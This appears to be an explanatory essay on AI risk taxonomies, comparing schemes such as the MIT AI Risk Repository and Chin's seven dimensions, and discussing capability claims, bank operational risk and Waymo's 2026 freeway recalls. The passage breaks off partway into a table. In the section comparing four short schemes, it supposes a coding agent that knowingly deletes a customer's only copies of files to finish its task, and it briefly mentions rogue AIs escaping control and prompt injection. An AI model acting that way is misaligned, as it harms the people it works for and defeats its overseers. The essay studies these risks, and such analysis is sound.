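# Taxonomies of AI risk and the wording of capability claims

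## What is a risk taxonomy, and what is a capability claim?

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into named categories by a stated principle. Researchers, governments and companies have produced dozens for artificial intelligence, and use them to decide which dangers to look for and who should be responsible for each. A capability claim is any statement about what an AI system can do, from "it knows organic chemistry" to "it fixed 40 of 50 software bugs overnight". Taxonomies depend on capability claims because nobody can categorize a threat without saying what the AI contributes to it. A system that recites facts about a virus poses a different danger from one that coaches a beginner through laboratory work, though someone speaking loosely might describe both as "knowing virology".

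### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, a wet floor is a hazard and a broken hip is a harm; the risk depends on how many people cross the floor, how likely they are to slip and how badly they fall. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk the same way (the definition is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*).

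The ISO/IEC guide breaks the probability down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose a hospital gives its nurses an AI chat tool that returns a wrong dose in one answer out of 1,000. The nurses ask it 500 dosing questions a week, so it gives a wrong answer about every two weeks. If a pharmacist catches nine wrong doses in ten, one reaches a patient about every 20 weeks. Without the pharmacist, one would reach a patient about every two weeks, a tenfold increase in risk with the same software. Even a precise statement about the AI alone gives only part of the likelihood of harm, and it doesn't give the severity, which depends on the drug.

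People disagree more about what counts as harm. Under the narrow ISO/IEC definition, a voter who believes a false story about a candidate has not been harmed, because the voter has suffered no injury and lost no property. OPSS, the UK government's product safety office, uses a wider definition in its 2021 risk lexicon, which includes mental, social and economic damage and the failure to deliver a benefit. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, also counts violations of human rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. Anyone who wants to treat false belief as a risk of AI needs one of the wider definitions.

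The meaning of "hazard" has also shifted slightly in AI policy. According to the OECD's article *Name it to tame it*, the organisation uses "AI incident" only for an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, and "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A hazard in this sense is an event, such as a near miss, whereas a hazard in the older sense, which is the one that matters for capabilities, can exist for years without anything happening.

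### What a taxonomy is for

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a sociological study of classification, describes a classification system as a set of boxes that people put things into so that they can do some kind of work. This definition is useful because it means the quality of the boxes depends on the work they are used for.

A risk taxonomy can serve as a checklist. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which describes a database of risks from existing frameworks, recommends that developers go through its categories one by one during design reviews, before release. A taxonomy can also give people a shared vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Without an agreed meaning, two committees could both report that they had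 dealt with privacy when they had worked on entirely different problems.

A taxonomy can also assign responsibility. *TASRA* (2023) sorts risks to whole societies by accountability: whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. Other taxonomies assign responsibility implicitly. Bowker and Star describe how, by 1930, the international classification of causes of death treated an adult's starvation as a misfortune but a child's as homicide, so a clerk who classified a child's starvation correctly was also implying that someone was to blame.

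Logicians and librarians have long held that categories should not overlap and that together they should leave nothing out. Bowker and Star add that the sorting should follow consistent principles throughout, but they report that no working system they examined met these requirements, and they doubt that any could. Their main example, the International Classification of Diseases, mixes at least four principles.

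An "other" category makes a taxonomy complete on paper, but nobody learns much from what it contains. Categories also go out of date. In 1650 the English mortality tables attributed 31 deaths to wolves and 9 to grief. By 1948 the international list of causes of death had no category for wolves, only for venomous and non-venomous animals, with separate categories for dogs and rats. AI risks change faster than causes of death, so a list that was complete when published may have a gap a year later.

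Slattery and colleagues found that many AI taxonomies give up clear boundaries between categories to cover more risks, while others stay short and leave risks out. Which fault is worse depends on how the taxonomy is used. In a checklist, gaps are worse, because nobody looks for a danger that isn't listed, whereas overlap at worst makes someone check the same thing twice. For counting incidents or allocating blame, overlap tends to be worse, because an event that fits two categories gets counted twice or gives two parties a reason to blame each other.

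Sorting risks is also different from measuring them. Slattery and colleagues say that their database does not capture how likely or severe the risks are. Two risks can be listed side by side even if one is far worse.

### Models, systems and tests

"The AI" may mean several things, and capability claims go wrong when the speaker and the listener have different ones in mind. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and found the boundary between the two unclear in many of them. They propose that, for present-day neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the layout of the calculation that uses those numbers). A system is a model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and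 outputs. The AI Act makes a similar distinction, treating models as essential components of systems but requiring something more, such as a user interface, before a model becomes a system (*AI Act Documents*).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The claim "It can look up this morning's exchange rate" is therefore true of ChatGPT but false of GPT-5 on its own, which has no way to look anything up.

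Courts have already had to distinguish between a model and the system built on it. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had drawn out the behaviour. It would have had more difficulty assigning responsibility if it had asked only what the model was capable of.

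Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically count as an AI system under the Act. Developers now run the leading models as agents on long tasks, so claims about these models concern actions as well as answers.

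Evidence for a capability claim often comes from a benchmark, a standardised test that uses a fixed set of tasks to compare systems. In 2025, leading models scored above 90% on a benchmark of undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. One cause is that some models' training data included the test questions.

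Uplift is the improvement in what a person achieves with an AI system over what a similar person achieves without it, whereas a benchmark measures the system alone. Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group that has access to the system with a group that has some baseline, such as an ordinary internet connection. If 30 of 100 beginners complete a task with a search engine and 45 of 100 complete it with the AI, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A system may contain a great deal of information and still provide almost no uplift if beginners could have found the same information themselves.

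### Knowledge claims and ability claims

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) did not mention conditions. Adding them improves the definition, because the same system may do a task well in English and badly in a language that is rare in its training data, or succeed with a web browser and fail without one. A claim that leaves out the conditions does not properly describe what the system can do.

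This definition is entirely about performing. People also describe AI in another way, with the verb "know". A knowledge claim has the form "the system knows X", and an ability claim has the form "the system can do X". Here are some invented pairs:

| Knowledge claim | Ability claim |
|---|---|
| The model knows organic chemistry. | The model can plan a synthesis that works in 8 cases of 10. |
| The model knows Portuguese. | The system can translate a two-page Portuguese contract without serious error in 19 cases of 20. |
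| The model knows how hackers break into networks. | The agent can break into 3 of 12 test networks, given four hours for each. |

"The model knows organic chemistry" is a broad claim, and the listener fills in most of its meaning from experience with people. A person who knows organic chemistry has usually spent time in a laboratory, can tell a sensible plan from an absurd one, and can follow a question asked in an unusual form. The listener can't assume any of this about a model. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system may do very well at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. The sentence also doesn't specify which parts of chemistry the speaker had in mind or what the evidence was (often it's an examination score). It doesn't establish whether an ordinary user would get the information either, since the developer may have trained the model to refuse.

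The ability claim is better in obvious ways. It has a task and a success rate, and another chemist could try to reproduce it. But it still omits a good deal:

- Which ten compounds? Aspirin is in every textbook.
- What counts as working: a trace of the product, or a usable quantity at a given purity?
- Did the model have access to a database of reactions? If so, the claim is really about a system.
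- Who carried out the plan? A professional may silently repair a step that would defeat a beginner.
- How did the two failures go? A plan that yields nothing is very different from one that starts a fire.

The claim "works in 8 cases of 10" is also less exact than it sounds. If those ten cases were a random sample and the only ones anybody tried, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 44% to about 97%.

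Knowledge claims can still be useful because they support predictions about untested cases. If a model knows organic chemistry, in whatever sense of "know" survives philosophical scrutiny, we have reason to expect good answers to questions nobody has asked it yet. A success rate on ten compounds gives no such reason to expect success on an eleventh, unless someone can argue that the eleventh resembles the others. The word "can" also causes difficulties, since a system may be able to do something it didn't do when tested.

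### Where the two questions meet

The repository of AI risks that Slattery and colleagues built has become a common reference. Its public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reasonably lists both too much capability and too little as risks, in neighbouring entries. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers capabilities that increase the potential for mass harm, for example through weapons development or cyberattacks. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions. An assessor therefore has to know how capable a system is, at what, and for whom, before choosing an entry.

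The synthesis planner belongs under both dangerous capabilities and lack of robustness, because the significance of its 8 in 10 success rate depends on whether a user needs one plan to work or all of them. Suppose each plan works with probability $p$, independently of the others. A criminal who needs only one success in $n$ attempts gets it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 96% for two attempts at $p = 0.8$. A drug manufacturer who needs all $n$ plans to work succeeds with probability $p^n$, which is about 11% for ten plans at the same $p$.

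The contrast is sharper at a success rate of 3 in 10. The criminal still has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, while the manufacturer's chance of ten successes in a row drops to roughly six in a million. The calculation overstates the criminal's chances, because the criminal must also recognise the plan that worked and survive the others without injury or arrest. The attempts may also all fail if the model makes the same mistake every time. Still, the calculation shows why "the system is unreliable" is weak reassurance about misuse.

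Slattery and colleagues allow for cases like this by stating that their domains are not mutually exclusive. Their entry on dangerous capabilities, though, mixes different kinds of things. Its examples include cyber-offence, which is something a system does, and situational awareness, which is closer to information it has about itself and its situation, such as that it is an AI or is being tested. Each of these is a hazard in the older product-safety sense, and whether harm follows depends on what else is present. The entry lists malicious people, misaligned AI systems and plain failure as the possible routes to harm.

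An assessor can't do any of this arithmetic from the sentence "the model knows organic chemistry" alone, because it gives neither $p$ nor the number of successes the user needs.

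## By what principle can AI risks be sorted?

An assessor who has a precise capability claim must still choose a principle for sorting risks. Writers on AI risk have mostly used five: the cause of the harm, the kind of harm, whether anyone intended it, the stage of development at which it arises, and the setting. Suppose an air-defence post on a tense border uses AI to classify radar tracks, and the system labels a flock of geese as incoming drones. The cause is an error by the AI, and the harm is any damage the gunners do in response. Nobody intended it, it happened after deployment, and the setting is a standoff between two states. If an airport installs the same software and the same mistake delays a few landings, the cause, intent and stage stay the same, but the harm and the setting are different.

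Each principle suits different work. Sorting by cause helps people prevent a repeat, because it shows whether to change the software or the people and procedures around it. Sorting by harm suits organisations that deal with the victims, such as a data protection authority that wants all the privacy cases together, whatever their cause. Sorting by intent matters mainly because attackers adapt. If engineers retrain the classifier on geese, the geese won't change their behaviour in response, but an enemy who has learned to fool it will look for another way once the first stops working. Sorting by stage of development shows who can still catch the problem, which before release is usually only the developer. Sorting by setting groups risks that depend on the same outside conditions, such as how two governments interpret each other's moves.

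### Building the MIT repository

Slattery and colleagues maintain the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines several of these principles. It had about 770 categories of risk in August 2024, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The version published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

The team registered its protocol in April 2024, then searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. The search terms combined words for AI, words for risk, and words such as "framework" and "taxonomy". Together with citation searches and early suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, software that learns from each decision and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front. They stopped after 7,945 records, when the last 50 had all been irrelevant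 and other conditions had been met, and left the other 9,343 unread.

This method can miss relevant papers. The reviewers already considered four papers essential, but a bug left one of them several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to a different learning model, that paper appeared within the first two records. The check is reassuring, but it could only work for a paper they already knew about.

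This first round gave the team 43 documents. Experts, framework authors and members of the public have since proposed another 122, of which 31 qualified. The team accepted half of the suggestions made up to March 2025, but about one in nine of those made over the rest of that year. Perhaps few broad frameworks are left to find, or the later suggestions were less suitable.

The repository includes only English-language documents that propose their own classification of AI risks across several sectors. The team left out documents that dealt with a single category of risk, so a study of AI and nuclear deterrence would have been excluded regardless of its quality. The repository's counts therefore measure how often a risk appears in general frameworks, not how much has been written about it or how likely it is.

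Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks using "best-fit framework synthesis", a method previously used in reviews of health research. Researchers using this method choose the existing framework closest to what they need and try to code every item with it. They then look for themes among the items that don't fit, revise the categories, and code again until every relevant item fits. This is much quicker than building categories from scratch, but the starting framework influences the result. The team tried to limit that influence by coding each risk in its authors' own words.

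The team had planned one common frame of reference but found two types of document. Some sorted risks by how, when or why they arise, others sorted them by what harm they do, and the team could not fit either approach into the other. A category such as "by mistake, after release" would contain both a wrong drug dose and a racist loan decision, so it would not help someone looking for cases of discrimination. A category such as "privacy" would group an accidental leak with a deliberate theft, although they need different remedies. The team therefore built two taxonomies and classified each risk in both where possible.

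### The causal taxonomy

For causes, the team started from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which has eight pathways. An AI system becomes dangerous either before or after deployment, and it does so on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently. The coders replaced the word "cause" with "actor" because "cause" seemed to include both intent and timing. An outside expert then objected that people use guns to kill people, but guns are not actors, so the coders changed "actor" to "entity". They also wanted a place for dangers that came from neither humans nor AI, such as aliens, which one paper mentioned.

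The final version has three variables, each with an "other" option for risks that are mixed or unclear:

- Entity: whether the risk is due to a decision or action by humans or by an AI system.
- Intent: whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which the team took to begin when end users, and not just developers, use the product.

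Coders can apply the definition of intent to software without deciding whether software has intentions. They still need to treat the system as pursuing a goal, and the definition depends on someone's expectations about the outcome. The definition of deployment is awkward because a model that a company uses only internally counts as undeployed, however much work it does there. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that developers now release, monitor and retrain models in cycles, so "before" and "after" are less distinct than the labels suggest.

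Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way. They attributed 42% to AI systems, 38% to humans and 20% to "other". (Elsewhere in the published article they give 37% for humans and 21% for "other".) Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. They coded 62% of the risks as occurring after deployment and 13% as occurring before it.

These figures describe how documents present risks, so the 42% for AI doesn't mean that AI causes 42% of the danger. A risk that appears in 40 documents can count 40 times. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, applies the same entity labels to real events, and its proportions are very different. It lists AI as the entity in 699 incidents, humans in 281 and "other" in only 8. Part of the gap is probably because accident reports usually include what went wrong, whereas a framework entry such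 as "loss of privacy" often doesn't, which pushes the coder towards "other". Some risks, such as a race between two countries to build AI, also produce few discrete incidents because they are hard to tie to a particular day.

Wording also affects how risks are coded. In the repository, 76% of entries on cyberattacks and weapons are coded as caused by humans, while 90% of entries on dangerous capabilities, which cover many of the same risks, are coded as caused by AI. A sentence about a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen belongs in the first group, and a sentence about a model that can design pathogens belongs in the second, though both may describe the same danger. Part of the split between human and AI causes therefore depends on which noun the writer made the subject.

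### The seven domains

To sort risks by kind of harm, Slattery and colleagues began with the six areas in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) by Weidinger and colleagues. Those areas had no good place for failures of AI systems' own safety, attacks on AI systems, or competition and weak governance. After several rounds of changes, the team had seven domains with 24 subdomains and could code 1,506 of the risks.

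| Domain | What it covers | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hateful content, worse performance for some groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | Accidental falsehoods, loss of a shared sense of reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud | 16% | 73% |
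| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power, worse jobs, competitive races, weak governance, emissions | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, AI welfare, multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

The typical document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only 3% of the documents mention the welfare of AI systems, and only 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting, although developers now run agents in large groups. A single published framework used as a checklist will therefore probably leave out about two thirds of the kinds of risk others have identified.

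The domains are useful for looking things up. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now sorts real incidents by domain and maps laws and policies to the risks they address, so a legislator can look for domains with many incidents and few laws.

The seven domains don't sort risks purely by kind of harm, though. "Malicious actors and misuse" is defined by intent, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" mostly by where the problem originates. Someone who believes a false story suffers the same harm whether a chatbot made it up by accident or a propagandist ordered it, but the first case belongs under misinformation and the second under malicious actors. This is one reason misinformation looks so small in the table. The subdomain that covers both deliberate disinformation and surveillance accounts for another 6% of all risks.

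The domains overlap, so a single reviewer put each risk in the one that seemed most relevant, with discussion where needed. Nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would classify a new risk the same way. Differences in classification would matter more for small domains. Moving 2% of all risks from malicious actors to misinformation, for example, would make the misinformation domain 40% larger.

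### Four short schemes

People rarely remember 24 subdomains, and most debates about AI risk use three or four categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviews more than a dozen overviews of this kind and describes their choice of categories as fairly subjective. Still, four of the best-known schemes are quite similar.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), added a third category, structure, to the familiar pair of accident and misuse. They argued that the pair draws attention to the last step before the harm, such as a person misusing the technology, when the conditions that made this step likely may matter more. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, sorts risks into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The *International AI Safety Report*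 uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to safety uses misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

| Scheme | Someone means harm | Something goes wrong | Conditions around AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organisational risks; rogue AIs | AI race |
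| *International AI Safety Report* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Misalignment; mistakes | Structural risks |

The schemes agree almost completely about deliberate harm but differ more over what can go wrong without it. Hendrycks and colleagues separate careless organisations from AI systems that escape control, which helps in deciding whether to inspect a company or its model. Google DeepMind instead separates misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, where it causes harm without knowing. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files after misclassifying them as duplicates has made a mistake. If there is evidence that it had correctly identified them as the only copies and deleted them anyway to finish its task, that looks like misalignment. An investigator can't classify the case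 without first establishing what the agent knew, and a log of its actions may not be enough to do that.

The terms in the last column differ the most in meaning. An AI race is one particular condition, whereas "systemic" and "structural" can cover almost anything that no single person or system brought about. "Systemic" also has an unrelated meaning in European policy. Chin lists the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A terrorist's use of AI to make a pathogen is therefore a systemic risk under the European code, but the *International AI Safety Report* classifies it as malicious use, a separate category from systemic risk.

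Accident and misuse seem to be too few categories to serve as a checklist of AI risks. In the repository, the clearest cases of misuse, in which humans intentionally cause harm after deployment, make up 18% of the risks, and the clearest accidents, in which an AI system unintentionally causes harm after deployment, make up 14%. Together these are about a third of the entries. Many of the rest are vague, so the figures don't prove that two thirds of AI risk is structural.

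Structure, however, is a different sort of category from accident and misuse, because every accident and every misuse happens under some set of conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition might lead a company to spend less on information security, after which one of its systems leaks to someone malicious. This example involves a race, an organisational failure and malicious use. The label it gets depends on whether the person choosing it works on treaties, company audits or policing.

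### Seven dimensions for one risk

Chin responds to this problem by describing each risk along seven dimensions, much as some psychiatrists now describe patients by degrees of several traits as well as by diagnosis. Chin describes six catastrophic risks this way, including attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and also geopolitical risk, by which Chin means the tension that arises when countries race to develop AI.

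| Dimension | Alternatives | Weapons attack | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | The model succeeds at something unwanted, or fails at something wanted | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or a combination | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent, or an interaction between several | Single agent | Variable |
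| Linearity | A direct causal path, or feedback loops and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Effects on those involved in the activity, or on outsiders as well | Internalised | Externalised |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order | Second-order |

In a biological attack, for example, someone who wants to kill many people uses a model to complete steps they would otherwise have failed at, so the risk is intentional and the responsible entity is human. It is a risk of competence that grows as the model improves, whereas better models would reduce a risk of incompetence like the one in the geese example. One attacker with one model is enough, so the polarity is single-agent. The path from the model's help to the release of the pathogen is direct. The deaths are a first-order effect, and a war caused by the attack would be a second-order effect.

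Chin attaches countermeasures to each of these answers. Those for an intentional risk include checking customers' identities and strengthening security around the model. Those for a competent risk include testing the model's capabilities before release. An unintentional risk calls for investigating past failures. The method therefore separates whether somebody wants to do harm from whether the model is good enough to help, two questions that the word "misuse" combines.

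Chin's classification of reach is harder to accept. Chin calls a risk internalised if its consequences fall mainly on people or organisations directly involved in the activity, and externalised if they spread to third parties. "Externalised" seems the better answer, because people who catch a pathogen on a train are surely third parties. Perhaps Chin counts an attacker's targets as involved, but an infectious disease spreads beyond them.

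Other answers are also unstable. Chin's discussion of the gradual loss of human control over AI treats both competency and order as variable, but the summary lists them as "competent" and "first-order". That is 2 disagreements in 42 answers by one author in one paper, and different assessors would presumably disagree more often. Chin does warn that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

The method is much less informative about geopolitical risk on some dimensions. Three of the seven answers are "variable", including the entity responsible and whether the AI works well or badly, since a race can raise tension whether the systems work or only seem to. The dimensions that distinguish this risk are linearity, reach and order, which all concern what happens in the world around the AI. Chin concludes that reducing the risk has less to do with developing and deploying AI than with managing relations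 between countries.

### Sorting by setting

One way to sort AI risks is by setting, into operational, geopolitical, and informational or narrative risks. Operational risks arise where people build, run or use a system, and geopolitical risks arise from relations between states. Informational risks arise when AI output makes people's beliefs less accurate, and narrative risks arise from the stories people tell about AI. No established taxonomy has this set of categories, but other schemes divide risks similarly. Chin mentions one that groups malicious uses of AI into digital, physical and political security, and a Chinese framework that divides the risks of using AI into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. A framework for robots and other physical AI, which the MIT AI Risk Repository added in 2025, divides risks into informational, economic, social and physical ones.

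Sorting by intent classes the geese case as an accident at both the airport and the border. Sorting by setting helps to explain why the accident at the border is so much worse. Suppose the software mislabels one radar track in 10,000 and handles 1,000 tracks a night, so that it makes a mistake about every ten nights. At the airport, this causes roughly three delays a month. At the border, a single mistake could be enough to start fighting, depending on how long the officers have to decide and whether the other side would believe that a shot was an error. An assessor would have to learn these things from people who know the two armies, because no figure about the software includes them.

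Setting also affects who can reduce the risk. The airport can fix its problem on its own, with better software or a second check by a controller. The army can improve its software too, but it can't set up a hotline to the other side without the other side's agreement. The same is true of deliberate harm. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers and a state that uses it to break into a rival's power grid are both misusing AI. The police may be able to arrest the criminal, but dealing with the state takes diplomacy or deterrence, and retaliation may make the situation worse.

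Sorting AI risks by intent reveals little about some of them. A minister might buy a useless system because of an inflated account of what AI can do, even if nobody meant harm and the system performed as its engineers expected. Calling this risk "unintentional" is correct, but the same label would cover a typing error. Classifying it under the stories people tell about AI at least directs attention to the account the minister believed.

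Someone studying AI risks in one setting, such as relations between states, would have to collect entries from several parts of the repository. Its subdomain for competitive dynamics covers races between companies as well as states and falls under socioeconomic harm, while weapons fall under malicious actors.

Sorting by setting also has drawbacks. A court needs to know whether somebody acted on purpose, which the setting doesn't show, so an assessor should record intent as well. Settings also overlap, since a government that spreads AI-generated falsehoods abroad creates a risk that is both informational and geopolitical. An incident can move from one setting to another. If the officers at the border recognise the geese in time, the incident is an operational failure to report to their software supplier, but if they fire and the neighbouring state fires back, it becomes a geopolitical failure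 as well.

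## Which AI risks are operational, and which are geopolitical?

Operational risk is a banking term. Banks already managed market risk (losses from moving prices) and credit risk (losses from borrowers who don't repay), and early programmes for operational risk covered whatever was left over, according to O'Reilly's *Definition and Drivers of Operational Risk*. The Basel rules, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold, now define it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems inside a bank, or from events outside it. The Bank for International Settlements, which publishes the rules, counts legal risk as operational but not strategic or reputational risk. For example, a loss is operational if a trader causes it by typing an extra zero, but strategic if it follows from a board's decision to open branches in a country with no demand for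 them.

The banking definition of operational risk needs two changes to suit AI. Banks count only their own losses, but most people who worry about driverless cars care more about pedestrians than about the operator's legal bill. The definition also includes outside events of any kind, so a bank that loses a data centre in a war has suffered an operational loss. For AI, it is more useful to count harm to anyone, limit operational risk to what goes wrong in building, running or using a system, and treat the war as a geopolitical risk.

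Most banks are fitting AI into their existing operational-risk categories, according to Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk*, though Deloitte doesn't give a number. Many use a standard list from ORX, an industry body for operational risk, with headings such as model risk, information security and conduct. AI incidents often fit several headings, so ORX added an "AI/ML" flag that a bank can attach to an incident under any of them. The bank can then count its AI incidents without moving them into a new category.

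Deloitte also lists five "AI native" risks that it thinks the old headings miss: invented answers, unintended capabilities or goals, prompt injection (inputs written to manipulate a model), users who attribute human qualities to a system, and overreliance. Overreliance is surely not native to AI. For more than five decades, researchers have studied how people work with automated systems, as Puscas notes in *AI Risks Taxonomy*, a short version of a 2023 report from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

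### How small failures combine

Deloitte gives the example of a bank whose model misclassifies transactions in its reports to the regulator, which leads to a fine and a damaged reputation. Only the fine would count as an operational loss under the Basel definition.

Suppose the bank reports 100,000 transactions a month, and a supplier changes its data format, which causes the model to misclassify 1% of them. This is a technical fault. The bank's procedure is to check 50 random transactions a month, and a sample that small will contain no errors about 60% of the time. In the third month an auditor finds an error, assumes it is a one-off and corrects only that error. By the time the regulator looks, several thousand transactions are misclassified.

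The bank could have stopped the failure at any of the three points, so it isn't very useful to ask which was the real cause. The cheapest remedy may have nothing to do with the model. For example, a monthly sample of 300 would miss the problem only about 5% of the time. The Basel definition suits such cases because it covers processes, people and systems together, so the bank can record the loss without choosing between them.

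Deloitte expects AI to make this kind of problem more common, partly because a model trained on incomplete data can seem to work normally until an unusual case exposes the flaw. The argument is plausible, but Deloitte sells advice on the problem and gives no count of incidents to support its prediction.

People can also cause failures when the technology works. Puscas describes attacks on friendly forces involving the US Army's Patriot missile system in the early 2000s. Operators trusted the system too much and its designers had given them poor displays, but the system did not fail in a technical sense. Puscas calls the general problem trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the system can do. An operator who has heard only that a system "knows" a friendly aircraft from a hostile one has little basis for deciding how much to trust it.

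### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had several operational failures in 2026. In April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

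Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. In June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and it began returning to freeways on 25 June with software meant to recognise roadworks better, slow down near them and give them higher priority.

The problem came back, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. In early November, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo released another software update on 6 November. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

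According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which seem to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It had not yet found a remedy for the problem with closed lanes, apart from keeping the cars off freeways.

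The technical fault is the best documented part of this case, but procedures mattered too. Road agencies plan many closures in advance, so a company can learn of them before its cars reach them. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify planned roadworks better and to let remote staff do more once a car had entered them, which suggests that both had been weak points.

The human part is harder to judge. No driver was there to make a mistake, but people at Waymo decided in June that the cars were ready to go back, and they turned out to be wrong. Whether that decision was an error at the time depends on what their tests had shown.

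The other November recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily obstructed the officer. An officer directing traffic may assume that a driver told to wait will keep waiting. The human procedure and the software each worked under ordinary conditions but failed in combination.

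Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless good. In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of 270 million driverless miles, which found 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes, against about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo said in June that it compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, regardless of fault. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

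The safety record and the ban are compatible. An average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving and is a poor measure of safety in rare situations. If one of the cars in a closed lane had hit a road crew, Waymo's total would have risen from about 185 to 186, and the headline figure would still have rounded to 82%, however many workers had died. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars in Waymo's data drove only on pre-mapped urban roads. When construction closes a lane, the road no longer matches its map.

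Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so in product-safety terms the department acted on a hazard rather than a harm. The lack of collisions is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if the 11 autumn entries were independent, the true collision risk could be as high as 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. Three of them happened on the same day, so they probably weren't independent, which weakens the evidence further.

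What the cars can do therefore depends on the conditions. The claim that Waymo's software drives more safely than people is well supported for the roads in the comparison. The claim that it can drive on freeways was true on most days in 2026, except near traffic cones.

### Two lists of geopolitical risks

Waymo could withdraw its cars from freeways without asking anyone, and California could order it to. No authority can give countries such orders. Writers disagree about how many AI risks to call geopolitical.

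Arda's *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) is a broad scheme, with 12 risks in four categories:

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
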